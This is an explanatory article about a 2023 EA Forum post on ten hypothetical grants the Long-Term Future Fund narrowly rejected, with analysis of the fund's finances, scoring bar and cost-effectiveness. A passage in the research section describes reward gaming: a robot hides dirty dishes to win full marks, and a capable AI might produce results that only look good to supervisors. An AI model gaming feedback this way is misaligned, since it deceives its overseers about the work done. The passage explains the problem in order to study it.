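# "Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected" (2023)

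## What was the post, and why did the Long-Term Future Fund publish it?

Caleb Parikh published "Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected" on 15 November 2023 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The post describes ten invented grants, each based on one to three real applications that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small charitable grantmaker, nearly funded that autumn but turned down because it lacked the money. The details are altered so that nobody can identify the applicants. Nine of the ten grants concern the safety or governance of artificial intelligence. Parikh wrote the list to show donors what the fund would probably do with an extra gift.

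Parikh published the post from his own account and wrote it in the first person. "We" refers to him and Linch Zhang, who post on the Forum as "calebp" and "Linch". The fund as a body did not sign the list, and Parikh warned in a footnote that others at the LTFF might not agree with his description of its near misses. Six weeks earlier, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Zhang, Parikh and Asya Bergal, 2023) had acknowledged "significant strategic confusion" at the fund. People there disagreed about how far to favour AI over other dangers and whether independent research was a better use of money than established organisations, so managers with different views would have drawn up different lists.

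The title changed after publication. The Nonlinear Library, a text-to-speech podcast of Forum posts, still lists the post under its original title, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (2023). That title made sense mainly to people who had read the same pair's August post and knew what "marginal" meant.

### The fund and the two authors

The LTFF was one of four pooled funds run by EA Funds. Donors gave to the pool, and a handful of fund managers chose the recipients. From 2017 it made small grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, mostly from advanced AI. It specialised in individuals and very young projects, with grants for things such as a few months' salary for a researcher or the cost of a workshop. When EA Funds announced in August 2026 that the LTFF would close, the fund had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching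 the Transformative AI Fund*.

Anyone could apply at any time for almost anything within that purpose. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, recalled that the fund ran three application rounds a year when she joined in 2020, and that she pushed for rolling applications after becoming chair in February 2021. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or roughly $35,000 each.

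A very small staff handled all this. Most fund managers had other jobs and gave the LTFF three to ten hours a week. The fund chose this arrangement on the theory that people who work full-time on AI safety or policy judge such projects better than professional grantmakers do. In Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2023), the fund manager Oliver Habryka estimated that the equivalent of one and a half full-time people handled about 250 grants a year. Decisions were slow as a result, and Bergal gave a median wait of 29 days and a mean of 54. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote in reply to Bergal that managers with so little time relied on their personal networks, which favored applicants they already knew.

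Parikh led EA Funds and was its only full-time employee. Zhang was a senior researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities and a manager of the LTFF. By August 2023, Zhang was also spending more than half the working week on EA Funds as a contractor, mostly on communications and strategy. Both knew the rejected applications well, but they were also trying to raise money for the fund, which gave them a reason to show the best ones.

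### What a marginal grant is

If a fund has $1 million and a ranked list of applications for $50,000 each, it pays for the first twenty. A donor who then adds $50,000 pays for the twenty-first, however good the first twenty are, because the fund would have paid for those anyway. The twenty-first is the marginal grant, the next one the fund would make if it had slightly more money.

Donors easily get this wrong, since charities advertise their successes. The LTFF liked to cite its June 2022 grant of $316,000 to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs promising alignment researchers with mentors and that later became an established source of staff for AI safety organisations. A donor who read about SERI MATS and gave because of it in November 2023 was more likely to be funding something like the first item on Parikh's list, $25,000 for further work on a language model that plays chess. The chess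 project might still be worth funding, but the donor ought to judge it separately from SERI MATS.

This is why the list consists of rejections. The best application a fund has just rejected for lack of money is the closest available example of what it would fund next. Parikh stressed that the ten were among the most promising rejections and were not typical. He also told readers to give the LTFF more if they preferred these projects to the next-best use of their money, and less if they didn't.

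### How the money ran short

The trouble began in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had promised large sums to the sort of work the LTFF supported. The fund's staff resigned together, and Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted the letter in which they apologized that many promised grants looked unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder in the area, had also lost money. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained that it would fund a smaller share of proposals because more projects were competing for its money and shares in Meta, the source of much of that money, had fallen.

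Meanwhile, applications to the LTFF kept rising. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023. FTX's collapse cannot explain all of the increase, since the exchange did not fail until November 2022. But the collapse sent more applicants to the LTFF and made each decision more consequential, as Bergal noted, because rejected applicants now had fewer other sources of funding.

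Donations had fallen to about $100,000 a month by the summer of 2023, which Parikh and Zhang attributed to the FTX crash, weak technology and crypto prices, and competition from other organisations with budget shortfalls. The fund had raised its funding bar, the average score an application needs from the managers, at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year, assuming scores meant the same thing throughout. Even so, the LTFF spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it held $992,870.53, enough for about one more month at that pace. It then put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the higher bar.

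In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied 40% or 45% of the LTFF's money through fixed grants, depending on which of the fund's own documents one follows. In August 2023, it replaced these grants with a 2:1 match. For six months, it would add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave the LTFF, up to $3.5 million, so donors had to give $1.75 million to draw the whole amount.

Both organisations wanted more distance from each other. Bergal was chairing the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, and announced that she would step down as chair. The match also addressed an old complaint that, under fixed grants, Open Philanthropy could give a dollar less for each dollar an ordinary donor gave, so that the donor would in effect have paid for some other Open Philanthropy project. Under the match, each outside dollar brought the LTFF additional money from Open Philanthropy, which would otherwise have spent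 it on other grants in the same area.

Michael St Jules suggested a less flattering explanation in a comment on the fund's August appeal. He thought the match might resemble a last large grant to a programme that Open Philanthropy no longer considered good enough. Parikh had cited Open Philanthropy's past support, and the match itself, as some evidence that it rated the fund well. They are some evidence, but a funder can value a grantee's independence and still have doubts about the grantee, and a temporary match is consistent with either explanation.

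### The August sums

Zhang and Parikh's appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023), came out on 29 August and covered both the LTFF and a sister fund for effective altruism projects. It set out the LTFF's funding calculations for the next six months.

| Item | Amount over six months |
|---|---|
| Grants at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of EA Funds' running costs | $0.2 million |
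| **Total the fund wanted to spend** | **$6.2 million** |
| Donations expected without a special effort | $0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Total expected income** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Shortfall** | **$4.1 million** |

To close the gap, the fund asked for about $2 million beyond the $700,000 it already expected. Open Philanthropy would add $2.1 million to the first $1.05 million of that, reaching the limit of its match, and the rest would be unmatched.

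The $4.1 million gap depends on the figure of $1 million a month, and was not money the LTFF owed. The monthly figure came from Bergal's estimate of where the bar should be, given how much money other funders had. It was the rate in spring 2023, about a third above the average for the year to March. Someone who thought the bar should be higher would have found a smaller gap, or none.

Not everyone inside the fund wanted the full sum. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including matching funds, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many SERI MATS participants had applied at the same time for money to continue their research. He was unsure about the value of funding beyond roughly $2 million.

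Readers of Zhang and Parikh also questioned how urgently the fund needed money. Parikh guessed, with little confidence, that $100 in August was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule found that implausible and wondered whether any recipient would prefer $10,000 now to $14,000 in three months. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, replied that extra money would almost always go to additional recipients rather than larger grants for the same people. Eth added that the fund could in principle promise grantees larger payments later, but saw many problems with this. Because many of the grants were salaries for six to twelve months, Maule separately suggested a milder option to Parikh: the fund could pay half now and hold another round once the larger donors arrived. That would have freed money for additional recipients, at least for three months, but recipients would have started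 work without knowing whether they would get the second half.

### Why there was a second list in November

On 13 September, Zhang reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million in cash and firm promises, which matching funds would bring to about $3.3 million, enough for grants of roughly $550,000 a month. This was a little over half of the target. Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the period, though it could still make good use of more. By mid-November, donors had given about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million that the match would cover.

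The recovery made a better list possible. In August the fund did not know how much it would raise, so it published composite grants for budgets ranging from $100,000 to $10 million over six months. Those tiers showed donors how the fund ranked its applications, but not which tier an additional dollar would fund. The September update mostly resolved this, because Zhang estimated that the money in hand would pay for everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the $5 million tier. By November the fund also had three more months of applications and a firmer idea of how much it could give away each month, so it could expect the next dollar to go to something similar to what it had just rejected.

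Zhang wrote on the Forum the day before the list appeared that this expectation held only if applications and donations continued much as before. Zhang added that the two tend to move together, which makes the marginal grant harder to predict.

The post was timed to fit the Forum's calendar. The Forum's *plans for Giving Season 2023* (2023), published in October, included a Marginal Funding Week in which charities would explain what they would do with extra donations. The plans offered the LTFF's August post as a model, with a footnote saying that it had, anecdotally, been very useful in getting people to donate. In *Participate in the Donation Election and the first weekly theme*, Lizka Vaintrob (2023) set the week for 14 to 21 November. It led up to a Donation Election in the first half of December, when anyone who had held a Forum account since 22 October could vote on how to divide a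 pool of donations among the three most popular candidates. The LTFF was a candidate, and Parikh's post asked for both votes and donations.

Vaintrob, who was organising the events, also wanted somebody to go first. Zhang did so on 14 November, posting a few examples in Vaintrob's thread, *How would your project use extra funding*, and promising something longer. Parikh published the post the next day, with a footnote thanking Vaintrob for encouraging the pair to write a quick update.

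## Which grants did the post describe?

Since each entry in the Long-Term Future Fund post draws on one to three real applications, all from roughly the previous three months, the ten stand for somewhere between ten and thirty. Parikh did not explain how he selected or merged them. For the August tiers, he and Zhang had drawn applications at random from groups sorted by score, as they explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

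Because the entries merge applications, an entry's dollar amount may come from one applicant and its credentials from another. The totals and averages below are for Parikh's composites, so they give only a rough idea of the actual applications.

### The ten grants

| What the money was for | Sum | Length | Per month | Applicant's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further research on a language model that plays chess | $25,000 | Not given | – | Machine learning engineer and competitive chess player; a year's work on an earlier LTFF grant |
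| Research on Australia's resilience to a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere | $25,000 | 4 months | $6,250 | Former academic with several papers in high-impact journals |
| A software engineer's move into technical AI safety | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,333 | Seven years at prominent technology companies; co-ran an effective altruism group |
| AI policy work and lobbying in Washington, D.C. | $40,000 | 6 months | $6,667 | Under three years' work experience, some of it in AI policy; degree from a top US university |
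| Completion of a PhD on reward learning and developmental interpretability | $100,000 | 16 months | $6,250 | Notable theoretical research; had supervised related projects |
| Independent research on AI alignment | $130,000 | 12 months | $10,833 | Several well-received posts on alignment |
| A report urging investors to press companies on AI safety | $30,000 | 4 months | $7,500 | Three years in responsible investment research; Cambridge philosophy degree |
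| Lie detectors for language models | $50,000 | 9 months | $5,556 | Two workshop papers, one of them a top-three competition entry; an earlier, smaller LTFF grant |
| Research on how AI models learn social norms | $7,000 | 4 months | $1,750 | Recent Cambridge master's degree in AI; about to start a PhD |
| An immigration lawyer, so that the applicant could take a US government job | $10,000 | Not given | – | British fellow at a Washington think tank with informal job offers |

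The ten grants total $467,000, an average of $46,700. The median is lower, at $35,000, because the PhD and the year of independent alignment research together account for $230,000, or 49% of the total. The other eight average just under $30,000. These are ordinary sums for the LTFF, whose 141 grants over the eleven months covered by *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) totaled $5,363,105, or about $38,000 each. All the grants except the Australian project concern AI, and they account for $442,000, or about 95% of the total.

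### Research

Six of the entries pay for research, for a total of $337,000, or 72% of the money. The most common subject is interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, beyond observing its outputs. Engineers design the procedure that trains a neural network, but they do not choose what the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal parts responsible for a particular behaviour, for instance by disabling one and checking whether the behaviour changes.

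Interpretability is a focus of the chess project, the PhD, the independent alignment research and the software engineer's career change, which together cost $305,000. The fund later became somewhat stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability. Zhang and colleagues explained that other organisations were by then funding and hiring for this work, so the LTFF wanted to encourage other approaches.

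Part of the chess project was to make a multi-modal model, one that handles more than one kind of data, play less aggressively. Parikh gave the larger aim as finding methods to make such models follow broad priorities. Chess is convenient for this because anyone can inspect the moves. In the previous year of funding, the applicant had produced only a training dataset and some initial analysis.

The two largest grants are both for projects that draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn from data, so a donor's opinion of the list depends a good deal on what they think of this theory.

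Many settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, produce the same behaviour. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two parameters, u and v, with an error of (u + v)². Only the sum matters, so adding 1 to u and subtracting 1 from v leaves the error unchanged. Within a fixed region, the settings with an error below some small number ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0, whose area shrinks like ε^(1/2). If the error were u² + v², the data would determine both parameters, and the settings with low error would form a small disc whose area shrinks like ε. The exponent, 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc, is called the local learning coefficient. A lower value means that the parameters can vary more without affecting what the model does.

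In small networks, changes in this coefficient during training mark stages of learning. The PhD student's field, developmental interpretability, studies how a network's internal structure forms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as an outgrowth of mechanistic interpretability that treats training as a sequence of phase transitions, or abrupt changes in what the network has learned. If the approach worked on large models, it could help developers notice new capabilities as they form.

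That was a speculative bet in 2023, and the evidence since then is mixed. Ji and colleagues ran the first test of whether the geometry in singular learning theory matches a known mechanism in a pretrained language model. They studied a model with about a billion parameters at 154 points in its training. They intervened on the model to identify the parts that match opening and closing brackets, then compared changes in the geometry around each part with changes in how much the part mattered. The median correlation was 0.51, but much of that reflected a trend across the whole model, and it relied on ordinary curvature, which researchers can calculate without the theory.

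The independent researcher's ambitious twelve-month plan also covered reflective stability (whether an AI system that can examine and change itself would keep its values), corrigibility (whether it would accept correction from its operators), collective identity and a theory of value.

### Why a partial view can hide the true reward

The other half of the PhD was about reward learning, in which a system works out what people want from their feedback and then acts on it. Sometimes the feedback fits several rewards equally well, a problem that *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls partial identifiability. This can easily happen when the person giving the feedback sees only part of the situation.

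Suppose a household robot can leave dirty dishes on the counter, wash them and put them away, or hide them unwashed in a cupboard. Its owner sees the counter but never looks in the cupboard, and gives the robot 0 for leaving the dishes and 1 for either washing or hiding them. The owner may want clean dishes and assume that an empty counter means the robot has washed them, or may only care about having an empty counter. Both explanations predict the same three scores, and even a thousand more scores from the same viewpoint would not show which is right. Yet hiding the dishes is worth 0 to an owner who wants them clean and 1 to an owner who only wants an empty counter.

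If washing the dishes takes twenty minutes and hiding them takes one, a robot that assumes its owner wants an empty counter will hide them every time, and the owner will keep giving it full marks. The PhD applicant proposed to demonstrate this kind of problem and its risks. The worry is that a much more capable system could similarly learn to produce results that only look good to its supervisors.

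The remaining AI research projects are smaller. One is a lie detector for a language model, which would try to tell when the model outputs something false despite having the correct information. Parikh's description of it breaks off mid-sentence, where the applicant's plan should come, so donors could not tell what method they would be paying for. The $7,000 project on social norms had a more definite plan. The applicant would build a model that considers several possible norms and adjusts to the cost of violating them, then submit a paper to a conference on multi-agent systems.

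Besides doing research, the applicant for the Australian project would have told the public there about nuclear risks and how to prepare for them.

### Career moves and advocacy

Three grants, worth $100,000, would mainly have helped people change jobs. One would have let a software engineer take courses, prepare for interviews with AI safety organisations and run interpretability experiments on Leela Go Zero, a neural network that plays the board game Go.

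Most of the Washington grant would have paid for a job search by someone at the start of their career. The applicant's concrete targets were to talk to more than fifty people in the field and apply for several jobs. The grant could also count as policy work, since its stated purpose was to make US legislation on the most advanced AI systems more likely.

The immigration grant had the most direct route to a result. The applicant already had informal offers from the US government and, by Parikh's account, needed a green card (permanent residence) for most US national security jobs. Legal fees and application costs came to $9,200, which Parikh rounded up to $10,000. He did not discuss whether the applicant could have paid or borrowed that sum without the fund, though the value of a grant like this depends mostly on that.

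The $30,000 report for investors was the only entry whose main product was advocacy. It would have encouraged shareholders in technology firms and chipmakers to press those companies to adopt safety practices voluntarily. The grant would have covered the author's salary, design, equipment and promotion. The report would have worked only if investors read and acted on it, and companies then changed their practices.

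### What a month of work cost

Eight of the entries state how long the grant would last. Together, these grants would have paid $432,000 for 61 months of work, or about $7,100 a month. The independent alignment researcher's grant would have cost roughly six times as much per month as the grant for the researcher on social norms. The comparison is imperfect because the $130,000 would also have covered computing and help with productivity, for someone living in an expensive place, while the $7,000 was mainly for living expenses.

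In an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues, Parikh explained that LTFF managers often offered about 70% of what they expected a person to earn in industry, especially if the person was new and unproven. The software engineer's grant would have covered 50% of his previous salary. If all $50,000 was pay, he had been earning $200,000 a year, and 70% would have come to $70,000 for the six months. His request was therefore fairly low by the fund's own standard, but it was still narrowly rejected.

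Grantees also pay for things that an employer normally provides, such as health insurance. In the same report, Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more for this reason. A grant of $130,000 a year would then be comparable to a salary of $93,000 to $108,000, before subtracting the cost of computing. Parikh noted that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, but he did not suggest that this applied to anyone on the November list.

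### Zhang's four examples

Zhang's answer in Vaintrob's thread on 14 November gave four examples, which Zhang called guesses and had not checked with anyone else at the fund. Two of them reappeared in Parikh's post a day later. The nine-month lie-detector project cost $45,000 in Zhang's answer and $50,000 in the post, so small differences between the sums may not mean much. The disaster-resilience project stayed at $25,000, and Parikh added that it was about Australia and nuclear war.

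Parikh did not carry over the other two. One was $50,000 for six months of work applying theoretical ideas about agency (what it means for a system to act towards goals) to existing machine learning models. The other was $5,000 for a master's graduate in mathematical physics to spend three months on interpretable value learning and apply for PhD programmes.

According to Zhang, the managers narrowly voted against the agency project even though an expert they respected had recommended the applicant very strongly. They rejected the mathematical physicist, despite high grades, a strong reference and the low cost of the grant, partly because they were not sure the work would make progress. The fund turned down the resilience project when it had to ration its money. Zhang added in a footnote that this vote was very close and that managers' disagreement about which causes deserved priority mattered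 for the decision.

The Long-Term Future Fund post leaves out almost all of this. Its clearest reservation is about the lie-detector applicant, whose earlier grant had gone fairly well but was not among the top 5% of the previous year's grants. Most of the other descriptions read like the case an applicant would make. For example, Parikh wrote that the social norms project was "expected to contribute meaningfully to the field".

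The missing reasons would have been useful to donors. Someone who worries about nuclear war might gladly pay for a project that the fund turned down because its managers were split between causes, but doubts about whether a project can succeed should concern any donor. Parikh linked to Zhang's answer in a footnote, so a careful reader could find the explanation for the resilience project, but donors had to guess the objection for most of the list.

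## What does the list show about the fund's bar?

All ten applications scored below a numerical bar, which Parikh did not state. The LTFF assigned each application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above the bar. According to the LTFF's August post, the bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023.

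If three managers scored a project 4, 2.5 and 2, its average would be 2.83. The fund would have funded it in June 2023 and rejected it in August, even if the scores stayed the same. One high score can also make up for low ones. With a bar of 2.9, a project with scores of 5, 2 and 2 passes because its average is 3.0, while a project with three scores of 2.8 fails.

Often there was only one score to average. In the fund's Ask Us Anything that September, Habryka wrote that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then quickly checked them. If only the first manager had scored the invented project, its score of 4 would have cleared all three bars. The outcome of a close case could therefore depend on who read it and whether anyone else scored it.

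In principle, a score of zero meant that a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant that the project would do harm even if it cost nothing. Managers applied this scale differently. One wrote in the comments on the August post that they usually gave a low positive score to projects that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such projects a negative score but offered to change it. Zhang and Parikh warned that scores were precise only near the bar, because managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would clear it. This imprecision matters less for the November list, which consists of close cases.

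### The August tiers

The bar depended on the fund's income as well as on the applications. The LTFF spread donations over a few months but did not normally save them for later years, so the less it received, the stronger an application had to be to get funded. The August tiers illustrated this for donors.

Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down, which showed the score an application would need to be funded at each budget. He grouped the applications by budget, and Zhang turned a random selection from each group into composite grants.

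| Raised over six months | Bar | Examples of what the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not given | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways that advanced models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability; $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $2,500 for two weeks' work on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety; $15,000 to translate a blog series into Spanish |
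| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results; $10,000 for a project management workshop |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not consider particularly useful |

Each row lists only projects that the previous budget would probably not have covered. The lowest budget was unrealistic, since Zhang and Parikh expected many managers to quit if the fund had only $100,000 for six months. The LTFF had also never spent $7.5 million in six months while the bar was 2.0, because too few applications met it.

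A reader pointed out that the random selection should have been more likely to pick larger grants, because donors care about what each dollar achieves. By the reader's figures, LTFF grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. If a tier contained one grant of each size, a random draw would be equally likely to pick either, but almost 99% of the money would go to the larger one. Grant size also matters when interpreting the November list, since two of its ten entries account for nearly half the money.

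Zhang also described a common type of applicant near the bar, who is finishing a degree at an Ivy League or comparable university, or has just graduated, and wants six to twelve months' pay for a research project. A mentor is excited about the project, but the LTFF's managers are not. The applicant has shown some interest in the field and above-average but not exceptional ability. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a little under 2.5 and just over 2.0. Signs of unusual talent or dedication would improve Zhang's opinion, and signs of dishonesty or recklessness would worsen it.

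By early September, Eth considered this sort of application well below the bar. The November list is consistent with that. Its near misses include an engineer with seven years' experience and an academic with papers in high-impact journals. Only the Washington job-seeker, who is early in their career, closely resembles Zhang's sketch. Some of the difference may be because Parikh chose from the most promising rejections.

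The fund's finances also suggest that the November bar was above 2.5. The $5 million tier went down to that score, and Zhang estimated in a September update to Zhang and Parikh's appeal that the money in hand would pay for only about half of the tier. The bar had probably started to fall by November, since Zhang, Parikh and colleagues later put its peak at around September 2023. They did not give the peak score, which may have been higher than 2.9.

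### Just above and just below the bar

In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's November post, a reader suggested listing some grants that had barely passed as well, to avoid discouraging applicants. The fund replied that those looked much like the rejected ones, and that quality did not drop sharply around the bar, although it had in the past. If so, a modest increase in donations would fund projects about as good as the last ones accepted, and a small scoring error would do little damage.

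A grant from the same period shows how close these decisions could be. The LTFF gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other resources for people interested in AI safety, although two managers who examined the application in detail doubted that it met the bar. According to Zhang and colleagues, the principal investigator strongly supported it. Habryka was not especially enthusiastic about any one of the group's projects but had heard of many people benefiting from its help. Others worried that the group had taken on too many projects, about fifteen, and that newcomers introduced to the field through its work might be unimpressed.

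The managers put the grant to a vote and it passed. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund leaned towards approval when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, on the theory that such grants were more likely to become big successes than grants everybody mildly liked.

By contrast, the agency project among Zhang's four examples narrowly lost its vote even though an outside expert had strongly recommended it. Support from inside the fund may have counted for more than support from an outside expert, though two cases are too few to settle this. Parikh's descriptions do not show whether any of the ten applicants had a fund manager's strong support.

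Whether a project met the bar also depended on how much money the applicant requested. Another reader asked whether the LTFF ever offered applicants less than they wanted. If someone will do the same work for 80% of the money, each dollar achieves 25% more (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), which could be enough for a narrowly rejected project to meet the bar. The reply was that the fund made such offers "fairly regularly", but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive. Parikh gave one sum for each project, so donors could not tell whether it was the original request or the least the applicant would accept.

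### How many applications passed

The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. From May 2023 to March 2024 it accepted 159 of 825, or 19.3%. Both rates include desk-rejected applications, which the fund refuses without a full evaluation, usually because they are out of scope.

Zhang attributed the lower success rate in 2023 partly to a higher bar, mostly due to the fund's lack of money, and partly to more spam. The published rates support the higher bar as an explanation better than spam. Excluding desk rejections, acceptance fell from 50.0% to 23.7%, a slightly steeper decline than when they are included. The same figures imply that desk rejections fell from about 25% of applications in the earlier period to 18.5% in the later one. Spam could explain much of the drop in acceptance only if a lot of it passed the initial check.

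The earlier rate of 37.4% may be too high. Bergal counted 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023, which is 30%, and that year falls entirely within the period the 37.4% rate covers. The two counts probably treat withdrawn or undecided applications differently. The drop to 19.3% is large even if the earlier rate was 30%.

A low acceptance rate can reflect weak applications as well as a high bar. In 2020 the fund accepted only 16% of applications, and Zhang's impression was that the applications were worse then. However, there is some direct evidence that good applications were going unfunded in 2023. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects in one batch that summer, but the fund was on course to support far fewer.

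### The bar after November 2023

The list soon went out of date. Donors gave enough for the fund to receive all of Open Philanthropy's matching money, and by June 2024 the bar had returned to roughly its early-2023 level of 2.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore told donors to read Parikh's ten examples as grants that the fund would now narrowly accept. An extra donation would fund projects slightly weaker than those on the list.

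That advice fits the interpretability projects less well. The fund had become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, so an application in that field might still have been rejected with a score high enough for applications in other fields.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (November 2024) describes nine new composites totaling $566,000. The average was about $63,000, compared with $46,700 a year earlier, but a single grant of $175,000 for three years of PhD work accounts for much of the difference. The smallest grant, $6,000, would have let someone with a full-time industry job spend weekends trying to replace parts of a language model with readable programs. Two biosecurity grants made up about a quarter of the money, while the 2023 list had none.

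The 2024 list mixes applications the fund narrowly accepted with others it narrowly rejected, and does not identify which are which. One reader said they missed having this information. The distinction matters because only the rejected projects show what another donation would pay for. If projects just above and just below the bar are similar, though, the mixture misleads donors only slightly.

Readers would also struggle to tell from the two lists which year's bar was higher. The 2024 applicants look at least as accomplished as those of 2023, and one had proposed DNA-order screening guidelines that international consortiums adopted. Yet the bar had fallen by June 2024, and Zhang had expected it to stay fairly stable in the following months. The 2024 applicants may seem stronger because their descriptions give more detail about their achievements.

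In December 2024, the fund returned to application rounds with deadlines. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, Zhang, Parikh and Habryka (2024) said this was partly because the fund needed to recalibrate its bar. They thought many more projects were now worth funding, but many of those projects had less money available to them. They also planned to set a substantially higher bar for urgent applications that could not wait for a round.

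The bar still mattered when the fund closed. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) listed, as one advantage of its plan for the remaining money, that the managers would not have to lower the bar significantly to spend it.

### What a score near the bar is worth

An application clears the bar by beating others competing for the same money, so the bar can move while the good a grant would do stays the same. In early 2022, for example, Zhang recommended $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform. By June 2023 the platform was performing as well as Zhang had expected, or better, but Zhang was less sure about the grant, partly because so much funding had disappeared that spending $200,000 arguably meant giving up much more.

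The managers considered cost when they scored applications, but a score of 4 did not mean twice as much impact per dollar as a score of 2. In the Ask Us Anything, Zhang wrote that funders in effective altruism lacked the detailed estimates of their grants' worth that good funders should have. Managers often compared applicants with one another instead. When Gabriel Mukobi applied for help with tuition for a Stanford master's degree, they judged him against graduates of the MATS programme who were near the bar, and gave him $40,680.

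Zhang also described the LTFF's bar relative to Open Philanthropy's, which the LTFF had tried to match in 2021 and 2022. In September 2023, Zhang thought the shortage had made the LTFF's marginal grants noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, but expected the two bars to be similar again by about October if fundraising went well. On that view, the projects on the November list were roughly as good as those Open Philanthropy was only just willing to fund.

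In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), Nuño Sempere tried to set an absolute standard. The charity evaluator SoGive had commissioned the work a few years before he posted it on the Forum in July 2026. He measured value in dollars per basis point, where a basis point is a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of an existential catastrophe.

Sempere's most demanding threshold assumes that funders would gladly spend everything they have to eliminate the risk. He put the available money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, for instance, funders could spend $5 million on each of the 1,800 basis points. His full calculation gives an average of about $5.4 million per basis point, and he would enthusiastically fund anything that cost less than that.

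For the upper limit, he imagined a project that employed 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduced the risk from 100% to zero. This comes to about $3 billion per basis point, and he would refuse anything more expensive. He placed ordinary technical AI safety research between the two limits, with a median of $26.7 million. That figure depends on guesses about how many people work in the field and how much risk they have removed so far.

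Sempere also cited an earlier answer in which Zhang put the acceptable price at $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. The table applies all four figures to a $50,000 grant, the size of the lie-detector project on the November list.

| Standard | Price per basis point | Reduction in risk needed from $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's ambitious threshold | $5.4 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
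| Technical AI safety research | $26.7 million | 1 in 5.3 million |
| Zhang's earlier answer | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 in 20 million to 1 in 200 million |
| Sempere's upper limit | $3 billion | 1 in 600 million |

Donors can't tell from Parikh's short descriptions where in this range a project falls, and longer descriptions might not help much. Sempere's inputs are subjective, and SoGive questioned several of them in an editor's note. His thresholds are still useful because they make the claim explicit. Someone who accepts the strictest threshold and pays for the lie detector is betting that it has about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

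The LTFF acknowledged the gap in a later appeal for support. *Less concerned about PR risks than most funders* said that a complete argument for donating would need to look at marginal grants, estimate cost-effectiveness or compare the fund directly with other opportunities. The November list supplied only the marginal grants.

Sempere had at first wanted to use the LTFF as a standard and recommend only projects that did better than a donation to the fund. He dropped this idea partly because the value of the fund's next grant fell fairly steeply as its budget grew, and partly because some years' grants might turn out far better than others. Since much of the money went to technical AI safety research anyway, he preferred to estimate the value of that research directly.

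## How did readers respond, and was the post a good case for donating?

Parikh's post drew a modest response. On *Donation Election 2023*, a Forum page that lists posts from that giving season, it has 95 points (the site's tally of readers' votes) and 12 comments, one of them an automatic summary. Zhang and Parikh's August appeal has 168 points and 31 comments, and a fundraising post by Rethink Priorities has 211 points and 43 comments.

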